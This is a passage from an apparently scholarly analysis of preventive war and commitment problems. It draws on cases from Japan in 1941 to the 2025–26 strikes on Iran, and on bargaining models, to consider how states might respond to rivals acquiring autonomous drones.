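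That result holds only if war destroys less than about 18 per cent of the stakes, and the Pacific war destroyed far more. It also assumes that Japan's chance of winning depended only on ships, although the United States had a much larger economy. Japan's leaders hoped that early victories would persuade the Americans to negotiate.

An embargo can end in a day, unlike a naval buildup, so Japan could have tried to recover its oil supply by withdrawing from Indochina and China, as the United States wanted. But its leaders were unwilling to give up what they had gained in years of fighting, and withdrawal would have left Japan dependent on a country that could cut off its oil again, so the deal had its own commitment problem. Japan could also have seized the oil of the Dutch East Indies without attacking the United States, but its planners thought the American fleet would then threaten their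 supply lines.

Copeland regards Japan's 1941 attack as a desperate preventive war by leaders who expected economic and military decline. Other scholars put more weight on Japanese domestic politics and self-deception. The two explanations are partly compatible, because leaders can recognize a real decline and still deceive themselves about whether a war would stop it.

Levy cites psychological research that may explain why Japan accepted such poor odds. People tend to take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, and they discount future losses less than future gains. A smaller shift in power can lead leaders facing decline to attack if, contrary to Fearon's assumption, they prefer a gamble to a certain outcome of equal value. Levy also notes that weaker states rarely start preventive wars against rivals whose lead is growing, but treats Japan as an important exception.

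### Israel and Egypt, 1956

In September 1955 Egypt announced that it would buy Soviet-made weapons through Czechoslovakia. The deal included more than 200 tanks and roughly 200 aircraft, many of them modern jets. Israel had only a few dozen jets at the time. Israeli officers expected the Egyptian army to learn to use the new weapons within months. This is the conventional case most similar to a sudden import of autonomous drones, because Egypt did not have to build factories and was limited mainly by training.

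Israel's two obvious alternatives to war were to buy weapons itself and to find an ally. According to Levy, its early failure to get arms from France or the United States strengthened the case for attacking, as did its leaders' widespread belief that a "second round" against the Arab states was inevitable. David Ben-Gurion, who became prime minister again in November 1955, favoured seizing the Straits of Tiran, which Egypt had closed to Israeli shipping, but his cabinet rejected the plan in December.

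In 1956 France agreed to supply Israel with tanks and jets. The weapons reduced Israel's expected decline, which should have weakened its preventive motive, but they also improved its chance of winning immediately. In July Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal, and Britain and France began looking for a way to retake it. They made a secret plan with Israel in October, and Israel invaded Sinai on the 29th, 13 months after Egypt's arms deal.

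Historians give different weight to the arms deal, the blockade, raids on Israel from Egyptian territory and the chance to fight with two powerful allies. Levy argues that even if Israel would not have attacked without the preventive motive, calling the war preventive is misleading if other conditions were just as necessary. The cabinet's refusal in December supports him, because the expected shift was already plain by then and Israel attacked only after it had gained weapons and partners.

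Israel withdrew from Sinai in 1957, so the war did not settle the dispute. But Israel and Egypt did not fight another war for more than ten years. In the earlier example, an attack was worthwhile for Northland only if its results lasted about six years. By that measure the war may have given Israel enough time, though French arms might have protected it during those years anyway.

### The Six-Day War, 1967

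In May 1967 Egypt moved troops into Sinai, expelled UN peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran again. Israel attacked on 5 June and destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground within hours. Dan Reiter counts this as one of the three preemptive wars he identifies, because Israeli leaders feared an attack. Egyptian commanders had planned one for late May, but President Nasser cancelled it.

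Some Israeli generals gave a different reason for attacking. At a meeting with ministers on 2 June, General Matti Peled said that Egypt needed another 18 months to two years to be ready for a full-scale war. He wanted to attack because Egypt was not ready, which is an argument for preventive war. Ministers who accepted different arguments could still agree on when to attack. Israel had also called up its reservists, and its economy could not manage without them for long.

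Bas and Coe explore a third explanation, in which Israel's nuclear programme helped cause the war. Both countries were working on nuclear weapons, but Israel was much closer to having them, so Egypt had a reason to attack first. Some historians argue that Israel believed the Egyptian troop movements were the prelude to a preventive strike on its reactor at Dimona, and attacked first to preempt it. The historians Isabella Ginor and Gideon Remez add that the Soviet Union wanted to stop the Israeli programme, flew reconnaissance over its nuclear sites and, to make the crisis worse, misled Egypt about Israel's plans.

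Many other historians dispute these claims, and Bas and Coe do not try to settle the argument. They use the war to show that the danger of war can be greatest before either side has nuclear weapons. Once Israel had them, it did not seriously consider attacking Egypt to stop it from catching up, because Egypt had little chance of doing so.

The 1967 war is therefore poor evidence about conventional arming, but it does show how an expected shift in power and a first-strike advantage can reinforce each other. If Peled was right about Egypt's timetable, Israel had a preventive motive to go to war that year, and because Egypt's airfields were vulnerable, it also had reason to strike that week.

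### The Musket Wars

In the Musket Wars, nobody knew when a rival tribe would get muskets, because access depended on where European ships landed in New Zealand. Before muskets, fighting between Maori tribes had usually been local, brief and limited to the summer, and many clashes caused few deaths. Once tribes such as Ngapuhi had muskets, they destroyed, enslaved or drove out neighbours without them.

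Bas and Coe base their case for a preventive motive on how easily muskets could spread. The armed tribes could not stop ships from trading elsewhere, and muskets cost little in goods that Maori had in abundance, so no agreement could have kept the weapons from spreading. The armed tribes may also have worried about what would come next. In the later years of the wars, some tribes used small cannons, hired European mercenaries, or seized or rented European ships for raids.

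Bas and Coe infer this motive from the circumstances rather than from any chief's recorded words. Other motives also fit the events. The Ngapuhi leader Hongi Hika returned from a visit to England and Sydney in 1821 with several hundred muskets and attacked tribes against which his people had old grievances. Potatoes, another European import, gave war parties food that kept on long journeys. Bas and Coe accept that potatoes made distant raids easier and that muskets reduced the attackers' losses.

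A lead in muskets did not guarantee victory at first. In about 1807 Ngapuhi took a few muskets to a battle at Moremonui, where their enemies ambushed them and won. The tribe had enough guns, and enough experience with them, to dominate its neighbours only later. The wars died down in the 1830s as most tribes acquired muskets. This is consistent with tribes having attacked because their advantage was temporary, but also with their having attacked because conquest was easy.

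### Britain and the German fleet

Germany began building a large battle fleet in 1898, and a law of 1900 doubled the planned fleet to 38 battleships, to be built over roughly two decades. Britain depended on its navy to protect its food supply and its empire. According to a Carnegie Council paper, Theodore Roosevelt, the future American president, said in 1897 that if he were an Englishman he would crush the German navy at the first opportunity.

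Admiral John Fisher, who became head of the Royal Navy in 1904, proposed to "Copenhagen" the German fleet, meaning to destroy it in harbour without warning. The term referred to Britain's attack of 1807, when it bombarded Copenhagen and seized the Danish fleet. By Fisher's account, King Edward VII replied, "My God, Fisher, you must be mad!" Fisher raised the idea again in 1908, but the government never adopted it. Historians disagree about whether he meant it as a plan or as one of the provocative remarks he was famous for.

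Britain refused, even though it would probably have won such a battle easily, because it had better alternatives. It could build more ships than Germany, and in August 1914 it had about 20 modern battleships to Germany's 13. It had also settled its disputes with France and Russia and made an alliance with Japan, which let it bring ships home from distant seas. Meanwhile, the Russian army programme forced Germany to spend more on its own army, and from 1912 Germany no longer seriously tried to catch up at sea.

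The German plan was also slow and easy to track. A battleship took two or three years to build, and the German parliament published the naval laws, so Britain could respond to each increase and check whether its response was working. In the model's terms, Britain kept the expected shift in power below the size that would have made war worthwhile.

Fisher's idea affected Germany even though Britain rejected it. Levy notes that German leaders feared being "Copenhagened". Tirpitz had planned for a "danger zone", the years in which his fleet would be large enough to provoke Britain but too weak to resist it. In February 1905 a junior British naval minister, Arthur Lee, said in a speech that the navy would strike before the other side could read in the newspapers that war had begun. Germans who wanted more ships could cite such threats to justify building them.

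Britain went to war with Germany in 1914 over Belgium and the balance of power in Europe, at a time when its lead at sea was secure. The naval race had helped to turn the two countries into enemies, but it did not end in a preventive war.

### Feared shifts that led to no war

Historians are much more likely to study why a war happened than why a year passed without one. Suppose leaders feared a large shift in power on 100 occasions and attacked on five. A historian who examined only the five wars would find a preventive motive every time and might conclude that such fears are extremely dangerous. The other 95 would be much harder to find, especially if the only evidence was a private remark like Fisher's.

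Levy points to several power shifts that led to no preventive war, including America's rise past Britain at the end of the nineteenth century. West Germany's rearmament between 1949 and 1955 alarmed France but also ended peacefully. Fuerst (2010), in *On the Strategic Implications of Power Shifts*, attributes this to West German efforts to reassure the French.

Britain and France also chose not to fight in 1936, when Hitler sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland while Germany was still weak. Scott Silverstone argues that British leaders feared a preventive war would leave Europe with an unstable peace that few people considered legitimate. Levy and Norrin Ripsman argue instead that Britain expected Germany's advantage to be temporary and made concessions to gain time to rearm.

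The plan was risky, because a state with a temporary lead has a reason to attack before the lead fades. In November 1937 Hitler told his military commanders that Germany should act by 1943–45 at the latest, because other countries' rearmament would then erode its advantage. Levy hypothesizes that a permanent shift in power gives the declining state a stronger motive for war than a temporary shift does. That may be right about the declining state but overlook the danger that the state with the temporary lead will attack.

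In Debs and Monteiro's model, a state may decide not to arm because it knows that its rival would see the programme and attack. Historians can miss such a decision because it produces neither a war nor a new weapon. Only some of the cases missing from the record would therefore count against the theory, by showing that expected shifts in power are less dangerous than the famous wars suggest. Others would show that the threat of preventive war matters even when nobody fights.

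### Statistical studies

Researchers who use large datasets avoid studying only famous wars, but they have to measure what leaders expected. Lemke (2003), in *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, defined a measure of the preventive motive and found that it was often present when states fought but had no consistent effect on the probability of war.

Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, reached the opposite conclusion. They built a statistical model to forecast each state's power and used the forecasts to estimate its future chance of winning a war. A state was more likely to start a war against another state whose chance of winning was expected to rise. Forecasts test the theory better than later events do, because leaders act on what they expect, but these forecasts came from the researchers and may differ from what leaders expected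 at the time.

A textbook chapter, *Commitment Problems*, gives a worked example of a simpler test. It covers pairs of states from 1816 to 2010 that were close together or included a major power. For states A and B, with capabilities C in years t and t + 1, it calculates

k = (C of A in year t × C of B in year t + 1) / (C of A in year t + 1 × C of B in year t).

The chapter measures the shift in power as 1 − k, replacing k with 1/k if k is above 1. If A becomes 25 per cent stronger relative to B in a year, k is 0.8 and the shift is 0.2. States were more likely to begin a military dispute in the year before a larger shift. The relationship was statistically significant, but the practical difference was negligible.

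Most of these shifts were far too small to make war rational in theory. The average was 0.08 and the median 0.05. Under the same simple formula for the odds as before, a shift of 0.08 between two evenly matched states changes the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points. The outcome measured was military disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as wars. Disputes may also cause the shifts rather than result from them, since a state that gets into a dispute this year has a reason to arm before next year.

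Levy identifies a more basic problem with the usual index of national power, which can miss a sudden jump. The index combines population, industry, soldiers and military spending, so it tracks gradual growth well, but a new railway or an arms sale would barely change it. Yet the Trans-Siberian Railway, which would let Russia move troops to East Asia, helped persuade Japan to attack Russia in 1904, and the Czech arms deal preceded the Sinai war. The index would not change at all if an army installed software that let its existing drones choose their own targets.

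*Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) presents a model in which a less likely but more extreme shift in power is more dangerous than a likelier, milder one. If that is right, a small chance of a breakthrough in swarms could be more destabilising than steady progress in guidance. The paper's statistical evidence, from pairs of major powers between 1816 and 1992, concerns a separate result, that higher interest on government debt makes war more likely.

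Schub's *Unfair fights* considers the balance of power before it begins to shift. In his model, preventive conflict becomes more likely when the declining state starts with a larger lead, so a rising state that has almost caught up is not especially at risk. He studies states in the early stages of acquiring nuclear weapons. The Musket Wars fit the idea, since tribes with guns attacked tribes without them, but the British and Japanese cases fit less well, because Britain left the much weaker German navy alone and Japan attacked a stronger rival.

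### How the cases compare

Levy's earlier article, *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, suggested that the motive for preventive war depends on how fast a state expects to decline, how far behind it expects to fall, how likely a later war seems, and how likely it is to win now. This list should also include how well the state can follow its rival's progress, because a state with that information can respond in ways other than war.

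| Case | Size of the expected shift | Speed | Visibility | Hostility beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1914 | Large in a war on two fronts | About three years | High | Rival alliances, but no known Russian plan to attack |
| Japan, 1941 | Very large once the oil ran out | Two to three years | High | Severe, with an embargo in force |
| Israel, 1956 | Large | Within about a year | High | Severe, with a second war widely expected |
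| Israel, 1967 | Disputed | Disputed | High for troops, low for nuclear work | Severe, with armies at the border |
| Musket Wars | Very large | Unpredictable | Low, since nobody knew where ships would land | Old feuds between many tribes |
| Britain before 1914 | Moderate, because Britain could build more | About two decades | High | Growing, but not yet severe in 1904 |

Britain differed from the states that attacked mainly because the threat it faced grew more slowly and it was better able to respond. It could afford to match Germany ship for ship, while Japan could not match the United States and Germany was struggling to pay for a larger army. Israel is a partial exception, since it attacked after finding an arms supplier.

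Russia's army programme, America's shipbuilding and Egypt's arms purchase were all public, but they went ahead and war followed. Debs and Monteiro's model would predict more restraint in arming. But Russia and Egypt also wanted weapons to protect themselves from their neighbours, and the United States was arming against Germany as well as Japan. None of the three countries considered the danger of a preventive attack a good enough reason to remain weak.

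The rising states also did not try very hard to buy time. Russia supported Serbia, the United States cut off Japan's oil, and Egypt kept the Straits of Tiran closed to Israeli ships. The declining states faced pressure instead of the generous offers in Fearon's model, so a smaller shift in power than the model requires could lead to preventive war.

Hostility is harder to separate from the other factors, because an arms programme can both cause hostility and make it more dangerous. Hostility was severe before the wars of 1941, 1956 and 1967, but Moltke considered war inevitable in 1912, when Germany and Russia were still at peace and trading heavily.

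## Strikes on weapons programmes, carried out and called off

Governments have also attacked weapons that a rival was still developing, and the best-documented cases concern nuclear programmes. *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, counts more than a dozen occasions between 1941 and about 2012 on which states struck nuclear facilities in countries without nuclear weapons. Most of these attacks came during wars that had started for other reasons. Governments also planned several strikes and then called them off. Documents survive from some of those decisions, so this record is less skewed towards attacks that went ahead than the record of famous wars.

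### The Soviet bomb before 1949

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. In June 1946 President Truman wrote a private note about stockpiling atomic bombs and dropping one on Stalin. Senior officials seriously considered a preventive attack, but Truman never ordered one.

Bas and Coe review the two usual explanations for why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to stop its nuclear programme. One is that the losses in a war would have been too great. The United States had sent most of its army home, so it could not have protected western Europe from Soviet retaliation. It had only 13 atomic bombs in 1947, and it knew too little about the Soviet programme to limit an attack to it. The other explanation is moral. Officials doubted that Americans would support an unprovoked attack likely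 to kill millions of civilians.

Bas and Coe point out that the United States could have started preparing for war in 1946, since it greatly strengthened its forces in only two years after the Soviet test and the start of the Korean War. They suggest that American leaders, like the leading state in their model, were watching and waiting, and put off preparing because they thought they had time. American intelligence agencies expected a Soviet test by 1953, with a small chance of one in 1951 or 1952. The Soviet Union succeeded about four years before the date they thought most likely, partly because its spies had learned more than the Americans realised.

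If this is right, Soviet secrecy helped keep the peace. If the Americans had been able to follow the programme closely, they might have attacked just before it succeeded. But the United States also held back when it had a clearer deadline. In 1950 it still had far more bombs than the Soviet Union, and NSC 68, a secret review of American strategy, warned that Soviet forces might be able to devastate the United States by 1954. It nevertheless rejected preventive war, partly because bombing alone would probably not defeat the Soviet Union and partly because many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

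The commitment-problem account explains why officials considered a war. They expected to lose a large advantage that no Soviet promise could preserve. Their fear seems reasonable given what Bas and Coe note about the Soviet Union after the test, which became bolder and approved North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. The account does less to explain why the United States stayed at peace. Bas and Coe accept that they cannot tell from their model whether American leaders thought a war was not worth fighting or thought it could wait.

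### China, 1963–64

President Kennedy was deeply worried that China would build a nuclear bomb. According to Fuhrmann, Kennedy's officials discussed options that included attacking Chinese facilities with small nuclear weapons and sending saboteurs from Taiwan. In July 1963 Kennedy asked his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would help restrain China or tolerate American action against it, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

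After Kennedy's death, officials took a calmer view. A State Department study of April 1964 concluded that a Chinese bomb would not justify an attack that would do serious political harm or carry high military risks. The United States would still have an overwhelming nuclear lead, so China would have good reason not to use its few bombs first. Bombers might also miss facilities that American intelligence had not found, and China could rebuild the ones they hit. In September President Johnson's senior advisers told him they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without provocation. They left open the possibility of striking the facilities if the two countries went to war over something else.

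China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. American analysts had expected the bomb to use plutonium from a site they had misidentified. It used enriched uranium instead, so a raid on that site would not have prevented the test.

The theory predicts this decision when the expected shift in power is small compared with the cost of war. Even so, Kennedy and Johnson's advisers worked from similar evidence and reached different conclusions, so the choice depended heavily on what particular leaders believed. Johnson also faced an election in November and was campaigning as the more cautious candidate. Five years later the Soviet Union, by then in a border conflict with China, considered striking Chinese nuclear sites itself and sounded out the Americans, but it also decided not to attack.

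### Israel's attack on an Iraqi reactor, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osiraq, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad that had not begun operating. Iran had bombed it the previous September, early in its war with Iraq, but had done little damage. The Israeli raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq was still fighting Iran and did not retaliate. The UN Security Council condemned the attack, and the United States briefly held back deliveries of fighter aircraft to Israel.

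The reactor was under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons, but Israeli leaders did not trust these checks. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said afterwards that Saddam Hussein would have built several bombs and destroyed Israel. Begin's stated motive was preventive, but he feared annihilation, whereas states in Fearon's theory fear a bad peace.

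Begin faced an election three weeks after the raid, and opponents accused him of attacking to win votes. The election may have affected the date, but Israel had been concerned about Iraq's nuclear programme for years. Fuhrmann reports that Israel approached Iran about a joint attack on Iraq's nuclear facilities in 1977, before the Iranian revolution made Iran and Israel enemies.

Later evidence suggests that Iraq wanted Osiraq to give it experience for running a larger reactor outside international safeguards, if it ever acquired one, and did not intend to make plutonium for bombs at Osiraq itself. After the raid, Iraq began a more determined effort to enrich uranium in secret. By one widely cited estimate, the staff of its nuclear programme grew from about 400 to 7,000. When the Gulf War interrupted the work in 1991, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. American aircraft attacked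 many of its nuclear sites in that war but left some untouched, partly because the United States did not know they existed.

Scholars disagree about what Iraq would have done without the raid, and so about whether the raid gained Israel any time. Fuhrmann thinks there is evidence that past strikes delayed nuclear programmes, but notes that others dispute this. The raid could also have helped Israel by luck, because Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 brought on a war that ended its nuclear programme, and Israel could not have foreseen that in 1981.

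A strike can backfire even if the attacker loses nothing in carrying it out. Suppose that Southland, if left alone, has a 30 per cent chance of completing a new weapon in five years. A raid would delay the weapon by three years but make Southland more determined to get it. If Northland discounts the future by a tenth a year, the raid leaves it worse off when Southland's chance of eventually succeeding rises above 41 per cent. If the raid delayed the weapon by ten years, the chance would have to rise above 86 per cent, so Southland's greater determination can cancel out a short delay more easily than a long one.

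### Syria, 2007

In 2007 Israel discovered that Syria was secretly building a reactor at al-Kibar, in its eastern desert, with help from North Korea. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush declined. He wrote later that the Air Force could have destroyed it easily, but that attacking a country without warning or announced justification "would create severe blowback". Israel bombed the reactor in September. Syria did not retaliate, and it bulldozed the remains, apparently to hide them from inspectors.

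Israel disabled Syria's air defences with a cyberattack and then bombed a single building. In *When Deterrence Fails*, Schram (2020) calls the raid an example of "hassling", his term for using limited force to slow a rival's growth in power without starting a full-scale war. He compares hassling to a steam valve because it can relieve the pressure that would otherwise lead to a preventive war.

Among nuclear cases, Israel's 2007 strike on Syria's reactor most clearly supports the theory of hidden arming. Syria counted on secrecy to build a reactor that Israel would not tolerate, and Israel destroyed it after finding out. Domestic politics explains little of the decision. Olmert was unpopular after the 2006 war in Lebanon, but he could hardly have ordered the raid to win votes, because Israel did not officially acknowledge it until 2018.

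Syria is not known to have tried again. The raid may have worked, or Syria may have been too poor and too reliant on North Korean help to replace what it had lost. The civil war that broke out in 2011 made a new programme unlikely in any case.

### Iraq, 2003

The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, saying it was hiding weapons of mass destruction. Investigators later found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. The war and occupation killed about 4,500 American soldiers and more than 100,000 Iraqis.

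Debs and Monteiro's model shows how a rational state could attack a programme that does not exist, but it assumes that intelligence never gives a false alarm. American intelligence gave several about Iraq. Analysts concluded, for example, that aluminium tubes Iraq had bought were for enriching uranium, although specialists at the US Department of Energy correctly thought they were for rockets. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and reported in March 2003 that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, but the United States invaded anyway.

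Both facts point to misperception, or to aims that had little to do with Iraqi weapons. American law had supported removing Hussein from power since 1998, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 American leaders were less willing to live with uncertainty. Fear of a future Iraqi bomb may have been sincere, but it does not explain why the American government gave so little weight to evidence that the danger was small.

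Hussein repeatedly obstructed inspectors, which is also hard to explain because he had little to hide and could not have won a war. He worried that inspectors would reveal where his forces were, and he did not want Iran to know how weak he was. Schram argues that Hussein also expected a punishment milder than war. When Iraq turned inspectors away in 1998, the United States and Britain responded with Operation Desert Fox, a bombing campaign that lasted only four days. According to Fuhrmann, it appears to have hit just one site that mattered to a nuclear programme.

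In Schram's model, a rising state decides how much to invest in new weapons, and its rival can accept this, respond with limited strikes ("hassling") or go to war. The rising state does not know exactly how good its rival is at limited strikes, so it cannot tell how large a programme would provoke a war. Getting better at limited strikes can then harm the rival. If the rising state believes that expanding its programme by 10 per cent would raise the chance of war by 10 per cent, it may hold back. But if its rival is so good at limited strikes that a 90 per cent expansion would raise the chance of war by the same amount, the rising state may go ahead. Getting better at limited strikes can also make the rival more predictable, so that it can no longer bluff about going to war.

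It is hard to confirm that Hussein reasoned this way, but the argument matters for autonomous weapons because Schram includes drone strikes among the tools that could have this effect. A country's threat to invade may be less convincing if it can easily destroy a factory instead. Its rivals may then build more weapons and, if they misjudge how much the country will tolerate, provoke the full-scale war that limited strikes were meant to avoid.

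### Iran since June 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and military sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the fighting ended two days later. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) lists seven declared facilities holding nuclear material as affected by the attacks and 13 declared facilities as unaffected.

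Before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from the 90 per cent considered weapons-grade. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, Iranian officials said that damage to the plants at Natanz and Fordow had stopped enrichment, but the 60 per cent stockpile had probably survived. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025. In September it agreed to procedures for new inspections, but it cancelled the agreement in November.

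On 28 February 2026, two days after a round of indirect US-Iranian talks in Geneva, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. They killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and struck more nuclear sites. Iran fired missiles and drones at American allies in the Gulf and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, causing a global fuel crisis. More than a decade earlier, Fuhrmann had named the closure of the strait as a possible response. A ceasefire in April and an agreement in June both broke down, and the war was still going on in early December. By November the Pentagon estimated that it had spent $48.3 billion on the war.

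#### How much time the attacks gained

No reliable public figure exists for the total delay. In the summer of 2025, American estimates ranged from a few months to about two years. The best later evidence comes from Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general. Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council in October 2026 that his agency had seen no attempt to repair any of the damaged facilities since June 2025. Iran's known enrichment plants had apparently been out of action for 16 months, then, which is longer than the lowest early estimates.

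But Iran might not need those plants to build a bomb. Jakes (2026) reports in the New York Times article *Trump Vowed to Thwart Iran's Nuclear Program. Here's Where That Stands* that the surviving uranium would be enough for nine or ten bombs after a few weeks of processing. Inspectors have not been able to verify the stockpile since June 2025, and they do not know exactly where Iran's newest declared enrichment plant is. Since 2021 they have had no access to the workshops that make centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. A small hidden plant could therefore matter more than the large damaged ones. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) describes new alarm about another site, Pickaxe Mountain, which President Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike.

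The attacks may also have made Iran more determined to build a bomb. According to The Yeshiva World's *Western Analysts*, Western officials think the risk of a secret Iranian weapons effort is higher than it was before the first strikes. Raw Story's *Trump just turbocharged Iran's nuclear ambitions in a big way* (2026), which summarises New York Times reporting on new American intelligence assessments, says the war may have made an Iranian bomb more likely. These are second-hand accounts of secret judgements, so they deserve less weight than inspectors' observations. They are compatible with Grossi's statement, because a government can want a bomb more and be less able to build one. By the same arithmetic as for the raid on Southland, a rise of about a quarter in the chance of an eventual Iranian bomb, for example from 40 to 50 per cent, would cancel out a two-year delay.

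#### Why the attackers struck when they did

Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025 fits the preventive account fairly well. Iran's stockpile was growing, and Israel had an unusually good chance of success because it had damaged Iran's air defences and badly weakened Iran's ally Hezbollah the year before. American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building a weapon, so the attack was not preemptive.

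The war of 2026 is harder to explain as prevention. Trump had said that the earlier strikes "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, which would have left little to prevent. His government also gave reasons for the war other than preventing a bomb, including the Iranian government's massacre of protesters and the hope of bringing down that government. Nobody outside the administration can say whether preventing a bomb would have been reason enough alone.

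Both attacks came while the United States and Iran were negotiating. In Fearon's model, talks fail because the declining state cannot trust the rising one. In this case, each side distrusted the other. In 2018 the United States had withdrawn from an agreement limiting Iran's programme, although inspectors had found that Iran was complying. Iran therefore had reason to doubt that giving up its uranium would protect it, and the attacks strengthened that doubt.

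### When states attack nuclear programmes

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) tested several explanations statistically. Fuhrmann and Kreps collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. They counted a state as having seriously considered an attack if its leaders authorised a strike but did not carry it out, if it asked another country for help with one, or if its leaders or cabinet-level officials argued for one in private.

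They found that three things make a state more likely to attack another's programme or seriously consider doing so: the two have fought before, the state with the programme is highly autocratic, and their foreign policy interests are very different. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not appear to discourage attackers.

Fuhrmann and Kreps find a statistically clear effect of earlier fighting, but its size is uncertain. They estimate it at 2.845 on their model's scale, with a standard error of 1.006, so values from about 0.9 to 4.8 are compatible with the data. Another team later reproduced the result from the original data and code, which rules out a mistake in the calculation but does not test the conclusion on new cases.

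The finding about retaliation seems to conflict with individual cases. In his own survey, Fuhrmann writes that the United States did not bomb China or North Korea partly because officials thought the military consequences would be too severe, and that in the 1980s India gave up plans to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant partly because it feared condemnation. The finding and the cases may be compatible if a strong threat leads governments to consider a strike whatever the likely consequences, which then help determine whether they go ahead. Attacks are also so rare that a statistical test could easily miss a real effect.

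The results support only part of the commitment-problem account. If an expected shift in power were enough by itself, the United States would have worried about Britain's bomb in the early 1950s, and Israel would have been more willing to attack Algeria's nuclear facilities. Fuhrmann attributes their restraint to the lack of serious hostility. In the theory, a friendly state that gains power does little harm because it is unlikely to demand much. But hostility can also make leaders exaggerate a threat, so misperception could explain the same result. The study measures past fighting and types of government, which cannot show whether leaders' fears were accurate.

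Fuhrmann also questions how much a state gains from nuclear weapons. He cites a study of more than 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001 to force another country to change its behaviour. It found that threats by states with nuclear weapons were no more likely to succeed than threats by other states. If acquiring nuclear weapons wins a state few concessions, its rivals have less reason to fight to stop it from acquiring them. But the study may miss some of the effect, because a weaker state can give way before anyone threatens it, as Northland would in the example.

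### How nuclear programmes differ from autonomous weapons

A nuclear programme often depends on a few large facilities. In the Second World War the Allies repeatedly attacked a single plant in Norway that made heavy water, which they believed Germany needed for a bomb. An air raid in November 1943 set production back by several months, and saboteurs then sank the ferry carrying the heavy water to Germany. Fuhrmann notes that Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each had one main facility, while Iran had at least six. A programme to build small drones in scattered workshops would resemble Iran's more than Syria's, and would probably be harder to stop than either. Programmes to build large uncrewed aircraft and submarines are closer to those of Iraq and Syria.

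Nuclear programmes also have clearer thresholds than autonomous weapons, which improve bit by bit. In 1981 Israel had a deadline, because bombing the Osiraq reactor after it began operating could have spread radioactive material. A deadline like this helps leaders agree that they must act now or lose the chance. A government that wanted to attack a drone programme would find it harder to show that the last possible moment had come.

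The third difference is that even a few nuclear bombs may protect a state from invasion, while its first hundred autonomous drones would offer little protection. A rival that fails to stop the state from acquiring drones can still build its own or develop better defences, so it has a reason to wait. Cooperative swarms might come closer to being decisive on their own.

The Iranian case may still resemble a future attack on autonomous weapons in one respect. The bombing closed Iran's large plants, but nobody outside Iran could account for 440 kilograms of uranium, which people can move by truck and hide in a tunnel. A drone's targeting software would be even harder to trace. After an attack on a drone programme, the attacker would probably know how many factories it had destroyed but not whether the software had survived.

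## Ways to make restraint believable

A strike on a weapons programme leaves the victim with the same reasons to arm and may make it more determined to do so. Northland's underlying problem is that Southland cannot credibly promise to show restraint once it has its drones. Some measures would make that promise believable, while others would make it unnecessary by reducing the shift in power or making an attack less attractive.

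### Bargaining over the weapons themselves

In the models of Fearon and Powell, the two states can divide the valley but not the drones. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, considers that restriction implausible, because states often negotiate over weapons and where to put them. He begins with a version of the commitment problem that lasts only two periods. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rising state's chance of winning in each period, and c the declining state's cost of fighting. War follows if

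p₂ > [(1 + δ)/δ]p₁ + [(1 − δ)/δ]c.

With δ at 0.9 and c at 0.1, a state that starts with a 30 per cent chance of winning a war would have to see that chance rise above 64 per cent to provoke an attack. The threshold is higher than in the earlier example because the game lasts only two periods, so a victory now secures fewer future benefits.

Chadefaux then adds a stock of military resources. A state's share of the stock determines its chance of winning in the next period, and states now bargain over both the territory and the stock. War now never occurs in equilibrium, however large or fast the shift in power would have been. The rising state gives up enough strength now that it cannot demand much later, so its rival does not have to trust it.

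Suppose Southland gives up half of its expected gain, so that its chance of winning rises from 0.3 to 0.45 instead of 0.6. The best peace is then worth 6.36 to Northland, slightly more than the 6.3 it could get by fighting. Southland can get as much as 3.7 from peace, compared with 2.7 from war, so it has good reason to make the offer.

Chadefaux gives many examples of such bargaining. The United States and the Soviet Union settled the Cuban missile crisis by negotiating over the missiles themselves, and in 2002 India and Pakistan withdrew troops from their border. On 30 July 1914 the French prime minister, René Viviani, ordered French troops to stay 10 kilometres back from the German border, but Germany declared war four days later. These examples show that states bargain over power, but Chadefaux chose them as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate how often such bargaining prevents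 a war.

### When this fails for autonomous weapons

If states go to war despite this option, Chadefaux reasons, they must have been unable to negotiate over power or would have lost too much by doing so. He names several possible causes, including third parties, domestic politics, resources that cannot easily be substituted for one another, and states that value the future differently. Third parties are probably the most important obstacle to negotiating over autonomous weapons. Southland may want its drones mainly for protection against another neighbour, and would be exposed if it gave them up to reassure Northland. Ukraine could hardly limit its drones to reassure another country while it is fighting Russia.

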